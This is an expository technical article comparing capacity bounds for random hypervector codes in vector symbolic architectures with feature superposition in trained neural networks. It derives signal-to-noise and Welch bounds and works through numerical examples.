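# Random hypervector capacity bounds as a baseline for superposition in trained neural networks

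## Hypervectors, features and the different meanings of capacity

Superposition stores several items in one vector by adding together a vector for each item. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and someone who knows those directions can often still recover the items from the sum. Researchers on vector symbolic architectures deliberately build such sums from random vectors and can calculate in advance how many items a sum will hold. Neural network researchers suspect that training produces something similar, and they want to know how many features, or properties of the input, a network of a given size holds. The calculation for random vectors is an obvious baseline for trained networks, but how good a baseline it is depends on what the two kinds of sum have in common and on which of several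 quantities "capacity" refers to.

The width d is the number of dimensions of the vector. A code assigns a direction to each stored feature, and m is the number of stored features. The number of active features, k, counts only the features present in one input, whose directions are summed in one vector. A language model might store features for thousands of public figures and have one or two of them active at any given word. Papers in this area use these letters in conflicting ways, so a formula copied from one of them usually needs converting to this notation.

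### Vector symbolic architectures

The older field grew out of a 1980s dispute in artificial intelligence. Symbolic programs could build structured expressions but handled noise and similarity badly. Neural networks handled both well, but critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that they had no way to represent structure. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, trace the replies: Smolensky's tensor products in 1990, Plate's holographic reduced representations from 1991, Kanerva's binary spatter codes in the mid-1990s, and Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme in 1998. Plate and Kanerva developed their algebra independently (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Gayler named the family vector symbolic architecture (VSA) in 2003, and its other current name comes from Kanerva's *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009).

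Nearly every scheme in the family starts by giving each symbol a hypervector, which is a long random vector. In Gayler's scheme each component is +1 or −1 at random, and in Plate's it comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the vector's width. A typical width is 10,000, the example given in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (Kanerva, 2025). At that width, the cosine similarity of two random hypervectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is typically about 0.01 in size. The designer can add a symbol by drawing another random vector of the same width, so the number of symbols, m, can go far above d.

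Bundling is the addition of hypervectors, which the VSA literature also calls superposition. A bundle resembles each of its members, but less closely as more are added. For example, if a bundle is the sum of nine random ±1 hypervectors of width 10,000, its dot product with any of the nine is about 10,000, while its dot product with another random hypervector is usually within a few hundred of zero. To identify a bundle's members, one compares it with every entry in a codebook, the list of all the hypervectors in use, and keeps the entries with large dot products.

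A plain sum does not record grouping, so a red square with a blue circle gives the same total as a red circle with a blue square. VSAs therefore have a second operation, binding, which in Gayler's scheme multiplies two hypervectors component by component and yields a vector that resembles neither. Undoing a binding inside a bundle leaves the wanted vector plus a remainder, which is discarded by a search of the codebook, known as clean-up. Kleyko and colleagues point out that the remainder counts as noise only because it resembles nothing in the codebook, and that the search would treat it as signal if it were an entry.

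Because the vectors are random, their statistics are known in advance. The similarity scores of present and absent items form two bell curves, whose overlap gives the error rate. Kleyko and colleagues find that this prediction closely matches simulations of three VSA schemes at a width of 256 and with a codebook of 64.

### Features in trained networks

Each layer of a neural network outputs a vector of activations, one number per neuron. Some neurons represent one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the explanation of polysemantic neurons that most later work starts from.

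Their basic unit is the feature, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The term has been hard to define strictly. Elhage and colleagues consider counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. They also consider counting only properties that humans can understand, but this would exclude properties that a network learns and people have not discovered. They tentatively settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that this definition is slightly circular.

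The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings (vectors that represent words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

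One reason to suspect that m exceeds d is that there are so many things worth representing. Elhage and colleagues observe that large language models have information about people of very modest prominence, and there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons. It is also mathematically possible for m to exceed d, since there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers long vectors from few measurements when most of the entries are zero. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with this too, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the counterexample of two features on two perpendicular axes. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

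The earliest version of the idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites is a proposal by Arora and colleagues that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to compress m artificial features into a vector of width d and then reconstruct them. The readout ended in a ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The loss weighted errors on some features more than on others, a weight they call importance. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,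 it stored all five as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more than d features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

In the network literature, superposition means holding more features than dimensions, in overlapping directions from which the features can still be read. Shi and colleagues make this readability a formal requirement: a single decoder must recover every feature in the set to a stated tolerance. Without that requirement, any long list of overlapping directions would qualify. This sense is narrower than the VSA one, in which even the sum of two perpendicular vectors is a superposition.

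### One sum, two kinds of code

If each fᵢ in the formula for h is 0 or 1 and the directions are drawn at random, h is a bundle. Despite this close resemblance, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) does not use the VSA capacity results. It mentions VSAs in a short list of connections that readers pointed out after publication. The entry describes the core ideas as "closely related to our notions of superposition", and the list opens with an admission that its authors do not understand the work deeply enough to review it.

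Elhage and colleagues say much more about compressed sensing, mostly about how it differs from their toy network. Compressed sensing can use any optimisation algorithm to recover the vector, while the network has only a single layer. It also assumes a fixed number of nonzero entries, whereas each of the network's inputs is nonzero with some probability. Its measurement matrix must have suitably incoherent columns, but the network learns its own matrix and may ignore some inputs to make others easier to recover. Compressed sensing also doesn't weight entries by importance. It requires d to be at least of order k log(m/k), and because the network is the weaker decoder, Elhage and colleagues treat this limit as an upper bound on superposition.

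For fixed k, this lets m grow exponentially with d. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, then k is about pm, and the required width is proportional to m·p·log(1/p). The packing ratio m/d then has a ceiling that depends only on p. Ignoring a constant factor that the argument doesn't determine, this ceiling is about 22 for features active in one in a hundred inputs and about 145 for features active in one in a thousand. The exponential capacity often cited in discussions of superposition therefore doesn't apply to features of fixed frequency. The bound also assumes that every sparse input is recovered in full, which isn't necessary for a network that drops unimportant features.

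The larger difference between the fields is that a VSA designer chooses the directions and keeps the codebook, while a trained network learns its directions and nobody has a list of its features. Researchers have to estimate that list, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large set of directions, called its dictionary. The experimenter picks the dictionary's size beforehand, so the number of entries is not in itself a count of the model's features. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) instead decodes language-model representations with VSA hypervectors for a list of predefined concepts. This method can test for concepts on the list, but the experimenters supply the codebook, so its size is not evidence of how many directions the model uses.

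### What "capacity" counts

Shi and colleagues tabulate seven quantities called capacity in this literature. A comparison with random codes only needs to distinguish how many directions fit in the space, how many active features can be read at once, how many bits the vector carries and which functions a layer can compute.

For a fixed limit on coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, the number of directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. This count is purely geometric and does not account for adding the vectors together. It is also not a strict upper bound on the number of features. Shi and colleagues show this by storing two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1, which gives the maximum coherence of 1. If each feature is active independently with probability p, a ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both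 are active, and it recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a forum post, also describes toy models in which the number of features can exceed the number of almost-orthogonal directions.

Scherlis and colleagues introduced a related measure, feature capacity, which describes how features share the dimensions. Feature i has capacity |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², and the capacities sum to at most d. Each of the two opposed features above gets half a dimension, and three features spaced at 120 degrees in a plane get two thirds each.

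Those three features also show why the number active at once must be counted separately. A ReLU readout recovers a single active feature exactly, at any strength, but when all three are equally active their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish the input from an empty one. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the general trade-off in terms of volume. A vector of d bits has 2ᵈ states. If features combine freely, m of them need 2ᵐ states, so m cannot exceed d, but if only one item occurs at a time, there is room for exponentially many. Real features fall somewhere between these cases. Given d, a codebook of size m and a tolerable error rate, the VSA bounds limit how many features, k, can be active at once. This limit depends heavily on the readout, since a linear readout needs a width that grows roughly with k², while a sparse search needs one that grows roughly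 with k.

Capacity can also be measured in bits. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one where k is far below d, d is far below m, and m is far below the number of possible patterns of active features. With m = 1,000 and at most five features active, there are about 8.3 trillion patterns. A vector that identifies the right one carries about 43 bits, or 0.43 bits per dimension if d is 100. Kleyko and colleagues report up to 1.4 bits per component for the best VSA recovery methods. Such figures cannot be converted into a number of features without knowing k and m. If the components are real numbers of unlimited precision, width alone does not limit the number of bits.

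Last, a layer wide enough to store features may still be too narrow to compute with them. VSA researchers regard operating on whole sums as their field's distinguishing feature, and *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) calls it "computing in superposition". For neural networks, Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit's result that a width of order log m can represent m yes-or-no features, but that for certain families of functions a network of width d and fixed depth can compute at most about d²/log d of them.

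### Which assumption has failed?

The random-code bound assumes conditions that a VSA designer can guarantee but that training may not produce. It assumes that the directions are random and independent, and that the readout compares the vector with a known codebook. It also assumes that all features are equally important and equally common, that they occur independently of one another, and that the vector only has to store them. When the bound doesn't match a trained network, we should find out which of these conditions has failed.

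Whether a network stores more or fewer features than the bound allows gives some indication of why the two disagree. A network that stores more may have arranged its directions better than chance would, or may benefit from a nonlinear readout or from features that seldom occur together. One that stores fewer may give extra room to important features, may use the width for computation, or may have been trained on data that contained nothing more worth storing. The apparent disagreement may also be only an error in the count, because m for a language model is an estimate, usually made with a dictionary whose size the researchers chose.

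## The signal-to-noise bound for random codes

When the directions in a code are random, the distribution of their overlaps is known, so we can predict how often a reading will be wrong from d, m and k alone. The derivation takes about a page of algebra.

### Signal and interference

Draw m directions independently and uniformly from the unit vectors in d dimensions. Make k features active, each with a value of 1, and add their directions to get the vector h. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with its direction wᵢ:

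wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ wᵢ·wⱼ

Here fᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the other active features j. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference.

We can find the size of a single overlap wᵢ·wⱼ by holding wᵢ fixed and choosing d perpendicular axes, one of them along wᵢ. The squared components of wⱼ along these axes add up to 1. Since wⱼ is equally likely to point in any direction, the squared components all have the same mean, 1/d. The overlap is the component along wᵢ, so its mean square is 1/d. Its mean is zero because wⱼ and −wⱼ are equally likely.

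With wᵢ fixed, its overlaps with different active directions are independent, so their variances add. The interference on an inactive feature therefore has variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d). An active feature doesn't interfere with itself, so its interference has variance (k − 1)/d. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, treats the two cases separately because interference produces false positives on inactive features and misses on active ones, but with more than a handful of active features the difference in variance is negligible. The signal is 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √(d/k).

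Interference grows only with the square root of k because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. At a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. Fifty overlaps of this size would add up to 0.78 if they all had the same sign, but with random signs their sum is typically about 0.11.

The number of stored features does not appear in this ratio, because an inactive feature adds nothing to h and so causes no interference. An inactive feature matters only because it adds one more reading that could be wrong.

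### From one reading to m readings

Suppose the readout classifies a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds 1/2. It then makes a mistake if the interference on an inactive feature rises above 1/2 or the interference on an active feature falls below −1/2.

The interference is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately normal, and its tails shrink very fast. The chance that its magnitude exceeds t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2k). Vompa proves this bound without the normal approximation for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, by bounding every even moment of the overlap.

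The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of m readings goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is true even when the errors are related, which is convenient, since all the readings use the same h. The total probability of failure is then at most 2m·exp(−dt²/2k). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for the width gives

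d ≥ (2k/t²) · ln(2m/δ)

With t = 1/2, the factor in front becomes 8k. People usually shorten the result to d ≈ 8k ln m. This drops δ, whose contribution isn't always small. With a million stored features and a tolerance of 1%, ln(2m/δ) is 19.1, while ln m is 13.8.

The guarantee covers any one fixed set of active features, and the probability is over the random draw of the code. A network has one code and many inputs, so the result means that at most a fraction δ of inputs will produce an error, averaged over possible codes. Some combinations of features will still fail, and a guarantee that covers every combination at once needs a width that grows roughly with k².

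### Where to put the threshold

The constant 8 comes from placing the threshold halfway between 0 and 1, which protects equally against false positives and misses. But there are m − k chances of a false positive and only k chances of a miss, so a higher threshold is better when k is much smaller than m.

Call the threshold θ. Among m − k inactive features, the largest interference is likely to be about √(2k ln(m − k)/d), so θ has to exceed this. Among the k active features, the most negative interference is likely to be about −√(2k ln k/d), so 1 − θ has to exceed the size of that. A threshold that meets both conditions exists if

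d > 2k · (√ln(m − k) + √ln k)²

The squared bracket appears in *On-Off Random Access Channels* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2009), which is about wireless communication. Each user has a random codeword and either transmits it or stays silent, and the receiver has to work out which users are transmitting. The vectors in the paper are complex, and real vectors need twice the width. Fletcher and colleagues note that the bracket lies between ln(m − k) and 4 ln(m − k) when fewer than half of the users are active, so real vectors need a width between about 2k ln m and 8k ln m.

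The formula reaches the lower figure only as a limit, and approaches it slowly because ln k must be small relative to ln m. With 50 active features, it gives about 4.7k ln m when there are a million features in total and 4.1k ln m when there are a billion. For the values of k and m that people discuss for language models, a constant of 4 or 5 is a better guide than either extreme.

The earlier paper *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) analyzes real vectors and a readout that is given k and picks the k largest correlations. It proves that a width just above 8k ln(m − k) is enough when the active features are equally strong and there is no outside noise. In simulations with 100 stored features and several levels of outside noise, the general form of this condition matched the widths at which the success rate dropped below about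 99.5%.

### An example at a width of 4,096

A width of 4,096 is common in mid-sized language models. The table gives the expected number of false positives at that width for a random code with equal amplitudes and the threshold at one half. The counts come from the normal distribution, not the looser exponential bound.

| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Threshold, in standard deviations | False positives, m = 1 million | False positives, m = 1 billion |
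|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 6.4 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 4.5 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 3.2 | 700 | 700,000 |

Raising m from a million to a billion multiplies the false positives by a thousand, while doubling k from 25 to 50 multiplies them by nearly 40,000. A code with a billion stored features and 25 active therefore makes fewer errors than one with a million stored and 50 active. Keeping the expected number of false positives at one while going from a million features to a billion requires reducing k only from about 45 to about 28. If the width is changed instead, storing a thousand times as many features requires about 60% more dimensions, while doubling the number of active features requires doubling the dimensions.

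This makes the packing ratio a poor measure on its own. With 25 active features, a random code at this width can hold a billion features almost without error, or about 244,000 per dimension. But if only 25 of a billion features are active at a time, each is active on average once in 40 million inputs. If each feature is instead active once in a thousand inputs, k grows in proportion to m. Setting k = m/1,000 in the formulas above gives about 47,000 stored features with the threshold at one half and about 70,000 with the best threshold, or between 12 and 17 per dimension. The calculation leaves out variation in k between inputs.

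Raising the threshold reduces errors considerably. With a million stored features and 50 active, a threshold of 0.6 cuts the expected false positives from 3 to about 0.03, with about 0.006 expected misses. With 100 active, a threshold of 0.7 cuts the expected false positives from 700 to about 4, with about 3 expected misses. The best threshold therefore extends the usable range of k, but errors rise just as steeply beyond it.

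The exponential bound is more pessimistic than the table because it includes errors in both directions and overstates the normal tail. For a million stored features and 50 active, 2m·exp(−d/8k) is 71, while the expected number of false positives is 3. The bound guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% only up to 26 active features. Vompa tested an estimate based on the normal tail in simulations, running 40,000 trials for each combination of width (64 to 512), codebook size (512 to 4,096) and number of active features (2 to 24). The measured failure rate approached the estimate as failures became rarer. The simulated widths are well below 4,096, but the approximation improves with d.

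### The published versions

Results of this kind go back to Plate's work on holographic reduced representations in the early 1990s. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) restate his problem in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. A vector holds k different symbols out of m, and success means that all k score above a threshold while the other m − k score below it. Plate concluded that the necessary width is less than 8k ln(m/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. This bound has the same form and constant as the bound for a threshold at one half.

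Frady and colleagues themselves studied the recall of sequences. A recurrent network takes in k symbols one after another, each from an alphabet of m, and transforms its state between steps, for example by permuting the components. The transformation gives every position in the sequence what amounts to a fresh random codebook. To recall the symbol at one position, the readout scores all m candidates and takes the highest, so it needs no threshold. The probability that it picks the right one is

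P(correct) = ∫ φ(z) · [Φ(z + √(d/k))]^(m−1) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The variable z is the deviation of the correct candidate's score from its mean, in standard deviations. The bracket is the probability that one wrong candidate scores lower than the correct one, and it is raised to the power m − 1 because all m − 1 wrong candidates must score lower.

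The derivation assumes that every component of every code vector is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the transformation between steps preserves this independence along with the mean and variance. When k is large, the choice of distribution does not affect the signal-to-noise ratio. It is √(d/k) for vectors of ±1, normally distributed vectors and vectors of complex phases, and simulations of each agreed with the formula. The ratio also stays the same when most components are set to zero, until some vectors become entirely zero. The same baseline therefore applies to much of the VSA family.

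When nearly every symbol is recalled correctly, the formula simplifies to a width of about 4k ln(m/2ε), where ε is now the error rate per symbol. The factor of 4 comes from comparing two noisy scores, whose difference has twice the variance of either. For an alphabet of a million symbols and a 1% error rate, a width of 4,096 allows about 58 symbols, close to the 62 that the best-threshold formula allows for a different task.

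Frady and colleagues also calculated how many bits about the original sequence survive recall. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for an alphabet of 27 and slightly more than 0.5 for large alphabets. Plate's approximation had implied only 0.11 to 0.15, largely because of the constant 8. Storing k symbols of log₂ m bits each in a width of 8k ln m gives 0.18 bits per dimension. The higher figure is correct, but it describes a vector so full that a sizeable share of the symbols are recalled incorrectly, although the rest still carry information. At a width of 4,096, half a bit per dimension is about 2,000 bits, the information in roughly 100 choices from a million, but this doesn't mean that 100 features can be read reliably.

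They then tried to beat the random code by using gradient descent to learn the encoding and decoding matrices of a linear recurrent network with 1,000 neurons. Accuracy rose to the level that the theory predicts for random vectors and stopped there, and very long training worsened recall of sequences too long for the network to store. This is encouraging for the comparison with trained networks, but the task was unusually close to the theory's conditions. Every symbol was equally likely, symbols occurred independently and all errors counted equally, so training could improve little except the arrangement of the vectors. The experiment did not test data in which some features matter more than others or tend to occur together.

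The results of Plate and of Frady and colleagues rely on the normal approximation, which becomes exact only as d grows. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) proves a bound without this approximation for any code whose components are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one with tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution. For vectors of ±1 and a fixed set of k active features, the probability that the interference on any absent feature exceeds a fraction τ of the signal is at most 2m·exp(−τ²d/2k). With τ = 1/2, keeping this bound small requires a width d of order k log m. If the vectors vary in length, as normally distributed ones do, the exponent shrinks by a factor that depends on the ratio of the shortest length to the longest, which approaches 1 as d grows.

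*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) reaches the same order with a different method. It treats the sum of hypervectors as a random projection, which maps a list of m zeros and ones to d numbers while roughly preserving lengths and inner products. For plain sums of ±1 vectors, it shows how to recover the exact number of members two sets share, using a width that grows with the product of the set sizes. Checking whether one feature is active is the special case where one set has a single member, so the product is k and the width is again of order k log m.

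Their set-membership theorem covers a harsher scheme that rounds each component to +1 or −1 after the sum is complete. Each component of the rounded vector agrees with the same component of a member slightly more than half the time, by a margin proportional to 1/√k. That is still enough for membership tests with a width of order k log(m/δ). For large k, this margin implies that rounding requires about π/2 times the width, or 57% more. Rounding after every addition does much more harm. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the first vector's contribution then halves with each new vector.

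These theorems give orders of growth without constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many features fit at a width of 4,096. Simulations give numbers, but these depend on details of the test. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (Mirus, Stewart and Conradt, 2020) added up random vectors and compared the sum's cosine similarity to its members with that to an equal number of non-members. With a threshold of 3/√d, the test could distinguish members from non-members in sums of about 25, 50 and 100 vectors at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. With a threshold of 2/√d, the sums could be about twice as large.

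These results suggest that k can reach about a tenth of the width, but only when the codebook size m is small. A sum of k unit vectors has a length of about √k, so its cosine similarity to a member is about 1/√k. This falls to 3/√d, three standard deviations of a non-member's similarity, when k is d/9. That gives 28, 57 and 114 vectors for the three widths, close to what Mirus and colleagues observed. A non-member exceeds this threshold about once in 740 readings. Their tests had only a few hundred non-members, so false positives had little effect. With a million stored features, there would be about 1,350 false positives for every input.

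### What the baseline assumes

Each assumption behind the bound enters the calculation at a particular point, and some are more delicate than others.

When the directions are independent, the interference has a mean of zero and its typical size grows as √k. This no longer holds if the directions are even slightly aligned on average. An average cosine of 0.01 between two directions is smaller than a typical random overlap at a width of 4,096, but because these contributions all have the same sign, 50 active features add 0.5 to every reading. That is enough to raise a reading from zero to a threshold of one half. A constant offset could correct for this only if k never varied. A learned code may also have smaller overlaps than a random one, although the Welch bound limits how small they can be when there are more than d directions. Vompa acknowledges that directions in language models are not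 guaranteed to be uniformly distributed and that the extent to which the models rely on this kind of readout is unknown.

The assumption of equal amplitudes matters because strong features interfere with weak ones. Fletcher and colleagues express this as the ratio of the weakest active feature's squared strength to the average squared strength. The width sufficient for the correlation readout is inversely proportional to that ratio. If one feature is half as strong as the rest, reading it reliably takes about four times the width. The bound also assumes yes-or-no readings. If a later layer requires each feature's strength to within 0.1, t in the general formula falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the constant rises from 8 to 200.

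For a random code and one fixed set of active features, the bound holds whether or not the features activate independently, because the directions are chosen independently of the data. But correlated features make k less predictable. If half of all inputs have 25 active features and half have 75, the average is 50, yet the expected number of false positives in the example with a million features is about 55 per input instead of 3. A calculation that uses only the average k will therefore underestimate false positives. Training can also exploit correlation, because a learned code, unlike a random one, can place features according to which ones occur together.

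The union bound weights all errors equally and counts even one false positive among a million features as a failure. This is a natural standard for a memory that has to return exact symbols, but a network trained to minimise an average loss may not need to meet it. In the table's case of 100 active features, with the threshold at one half, the readout classifies 99.93% of the inactive features correctly, but seven out of eight features it marks as active are false positives. Which of these figures matters depends on what the network does with the readout and how much each feature contributes to its loss.

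Finally, the readout computes an inner product for each feature and applies a threshold, all in one step. Fletcher and colleagues call the resulting interference "self-noise" because it comes from the other active features and remains even without outside noise. It acts as noise only when the readout considers each feature separately, and iterative readouts reduce it by subtracting the features they have already identified.

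## How much a better arrangement of directions can gain

Training could presumably improve on a random code by moving the directions apart, but the gain should be small when there are many more features than dimensions and all features are equally important, equally common and active independently of one another. Every pair's overlap then matters equally, and interference depends mainly on the average squared overlap between directions. No arrangement can push this average below a certain floor, and with so many features, random directions are already very close to it.

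### The floor on average overlap

Write the m unit directions as the columns of a matrix W, and let G = WᵀW be the m × m table of their inner products. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the diagonal sums to m, and therefore so do the eigenvalues of G. At most d of these eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when all d are equal to m/d, so it is at least m²/d. This sum is also the sum of the squares of all the entries of G. Subtracting the m diagonal entries and dividing by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives

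mean squared overlap ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

This is the Welch bound. Shi and colleagues note that a code reaches the bound exactly when it is a tight frame, meaning that its directions cover all d dimensions evenly (WWᵀ is m/d times the identity matrix).

The mean squared overlap of a random code is 1/d. The best arrangement multiplies this by (m − d)/(m − 1), or roughly 1 − d/m. It therefore halves the mean squared overlap when there are two features per dimension, but reduces it by only 10% when there are ten and by 1% when there are a hundred.

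We can also express the gain as a number of features. If each feature is active with a small probability p, the variance of the interference on one feature is about p times the sum of its squared overlaps with the others. On average, that sum is (m − 1)/d in a random code and m/d − 1 in a tight frame. The difference is almost exactly 1 for any m, so a tight frame lowers the variance by about p. Adding d more features would raise it by the same amount, so a tight frame can hold about one more feature per dimension than a random code with the same interference. In the earlier example, where each feature was active once in a thousand inputs, a random code at a width of 4,096 held between 12 and 17 features per dimension, and a tight frame would hold between 13 and 18.

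*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) scores trained networks on a scale where 0 is the Welch value, for the best possible code, and 1 is the value for a random code. The two values differ by only about 1/m, so the scale is very sensitive for large codes. At a hundred features per dimension, a code with a mean squared overlap just 1% above the random value would score 2.

### Why small examples are misleading

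Arrangement matters a great deal when m is close to d. For d + 1 directions, the best arrangement is a simplex, such as a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in three dimensions, and every overlap is −1/d. At a width of 4,096, these overlaps are 64 times smaller in magnitude than typical random ones. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (Bukh and Cox, 2018) studies how to place slightly more than d directions as close to perpendicular as possible. But a layer that stores 4,097 features in 4,096 dimensions holds only one more feature than it could without superposition.

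The shapes in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also come from spaces with very few dimensions. Random directions in a plane have a mean squared overlap of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a triangle and 3/8 for a pentagon. A random draw in the plane can also be much worse than average, for example when two directions nearly coincide. The shapes depend on the features' frequency and importance as well as on geometry, but even their geometric advantage over random codes doesn't carry over to wide layers with many features per dimension.

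Two antipodal pairs in a plane have a mean squared overlap of 1/3, the lowest possible for four directions, but their coherence (the largest absolute overlap) is 1, the highest possible. Four directions spaced 45 degrees apart have the same mean squared overlap and a coherence of 0.71. The average overlap of a code can therefore be a poor guide to its largest overlap.

### Average overlap and largest overlap

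Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the largest squared overlap among all pairs of m random directions in d dimensions is about (4 ln m − ln ln m)/d. The typical overlap is about 1/√d. With a million features at a width of 4,096, the largest overlap is about 0.11, or about seven times the typical one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a set of synthetic tests for sparse autoencoders, use a measure that falls between these two. They take each feature's largest overlap with any other feature and average it over all features. For random directions the result is roughly √(2 ln m/d), or about 0.08 in the same example. (The shortcut printed in their paper omits the 2, but their exact formula and their numbers are consistent with it.)

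This measure grows very slowly with m. Their exact formula gives about 0.08 for 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions and about 0.16 for 100,000 in 768 dimensions. The larger space has about eleven times as many dimensions and holds a hundred million times as many directions, yet the measure is half as large. Most of that difference comes from the number of dimensions alone, since a typical overlap is 0.011 in the larger space and 0.036 in the smaller one, however many directions each contains. The comparison also leaves out how many features are active.

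Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the best possible placement would give essentially the same values as random placement. The Welch bound implies this for the mean squared overlap, but the conclusion is too strong for the largest overlaps, at least when there are only about ten features per dimension. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, tried to find sets of directions with the smallest possible coherence, using methods such as drawing twice as many random directions as needed and discarding the worst half, or pushing the directions apart with gradient descent. The best set found for 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions had a coherence of 0.082. The table compares this with calculated values for a random code of the same size.

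| 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions | Random code | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.0361 | at least 0.0343, by the Welch bound |
| Each feature's largest overlap, averaged | 0.14 | at most 0.082 |
| Largest overlap of any pair | 0.20 | 0.082 |

Optimisation more than halved the largest overlap, but no arrangement could reduce the root-mean-square overlap by more than 5%. The limit on the root-mean-square overlap matters more when many features are active, because the interference is then a sum of many overlaps. With 20 active features, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.161 in the random code and at least 0.153 in any other arrangement.

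The result also depends on what the optimiser minimises. Luisto mentions an earlier demonstration that minimised the average overlap and left some pairs with very large overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso minimise the sum of squared overlaps to prepare their benchmark of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. At that ratio, the Welch bound allows less than a 5% reduction in this sum compared with random directions, so it isn't surprising that the prepared code still has the value of 0.15 that their formula gives for random directions.

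### Room for directions and room for features

The usual geometric reason for expecting superposition to work is that exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a d-dimensional space. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the exponent as of order ε²d, where ε is the largest overlap allowed, and adds that interference is tolerable only when few features are active at once. Without that condition, fitting exponentially many directions doesn't imply that exponentially many features can be used.

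At practical widths, the usual proof guarantees far fewer nearly perpendicular directions than actually exist. It uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that m points can be mapped into a space of order (ln m)/ε² dimensions while roughly preserving all the distances between them. Applying the lemma to m perpendicular directions yields m nearly perpendicular ones. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions this guarantees only 13 directions with overlaps below 1/3, even though 768 perpendicular directions exist. For overlaps below 0.1, the lemma guarantees more directions than dimensions only when the space has nearly 30,000 dimensions.

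Sphere packing gives an upper limit on the number of directions. If each direction is surrounded by a cap on the surface of a sphere, and the caps are small enough not to touch, their total area can't exceed the sphere's. For overlaps of at most 0.1 in 768 dimensions, Luisto's limit is about 10¹³⁴ directions. But the same calculation gives about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly perpendicular directions, when the correct answer is 768, so it is too loose to show that random placement is nearly optimal.

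Random codes are a better guide. From the distribution of overlaps, we can estimate that about 19 random directions can be drawn at a width of 768 before we expect a pair to overlap by more than 0.1, compared with about 120,000 at 4,096 and about 4 billion at 8,192. The count therefore does grow exponentially at the widths of large language models. At smaller widths, careful placement allows far more directions than random drawing, since Luisto's 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions all meet the same limit.

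However, a limit of 0.1 on each overlap guarantees correct readings only when at most four features are active, because five overlaps of 0.1 with the same sign add up to the threshold of 0.5. To guarantee correct readings with 50 active features in this way, every overlap would have to be below 0.01. At a width of 4,096, the Welch bound then allows fewer than 7,000 directions, rather than exponentially many.

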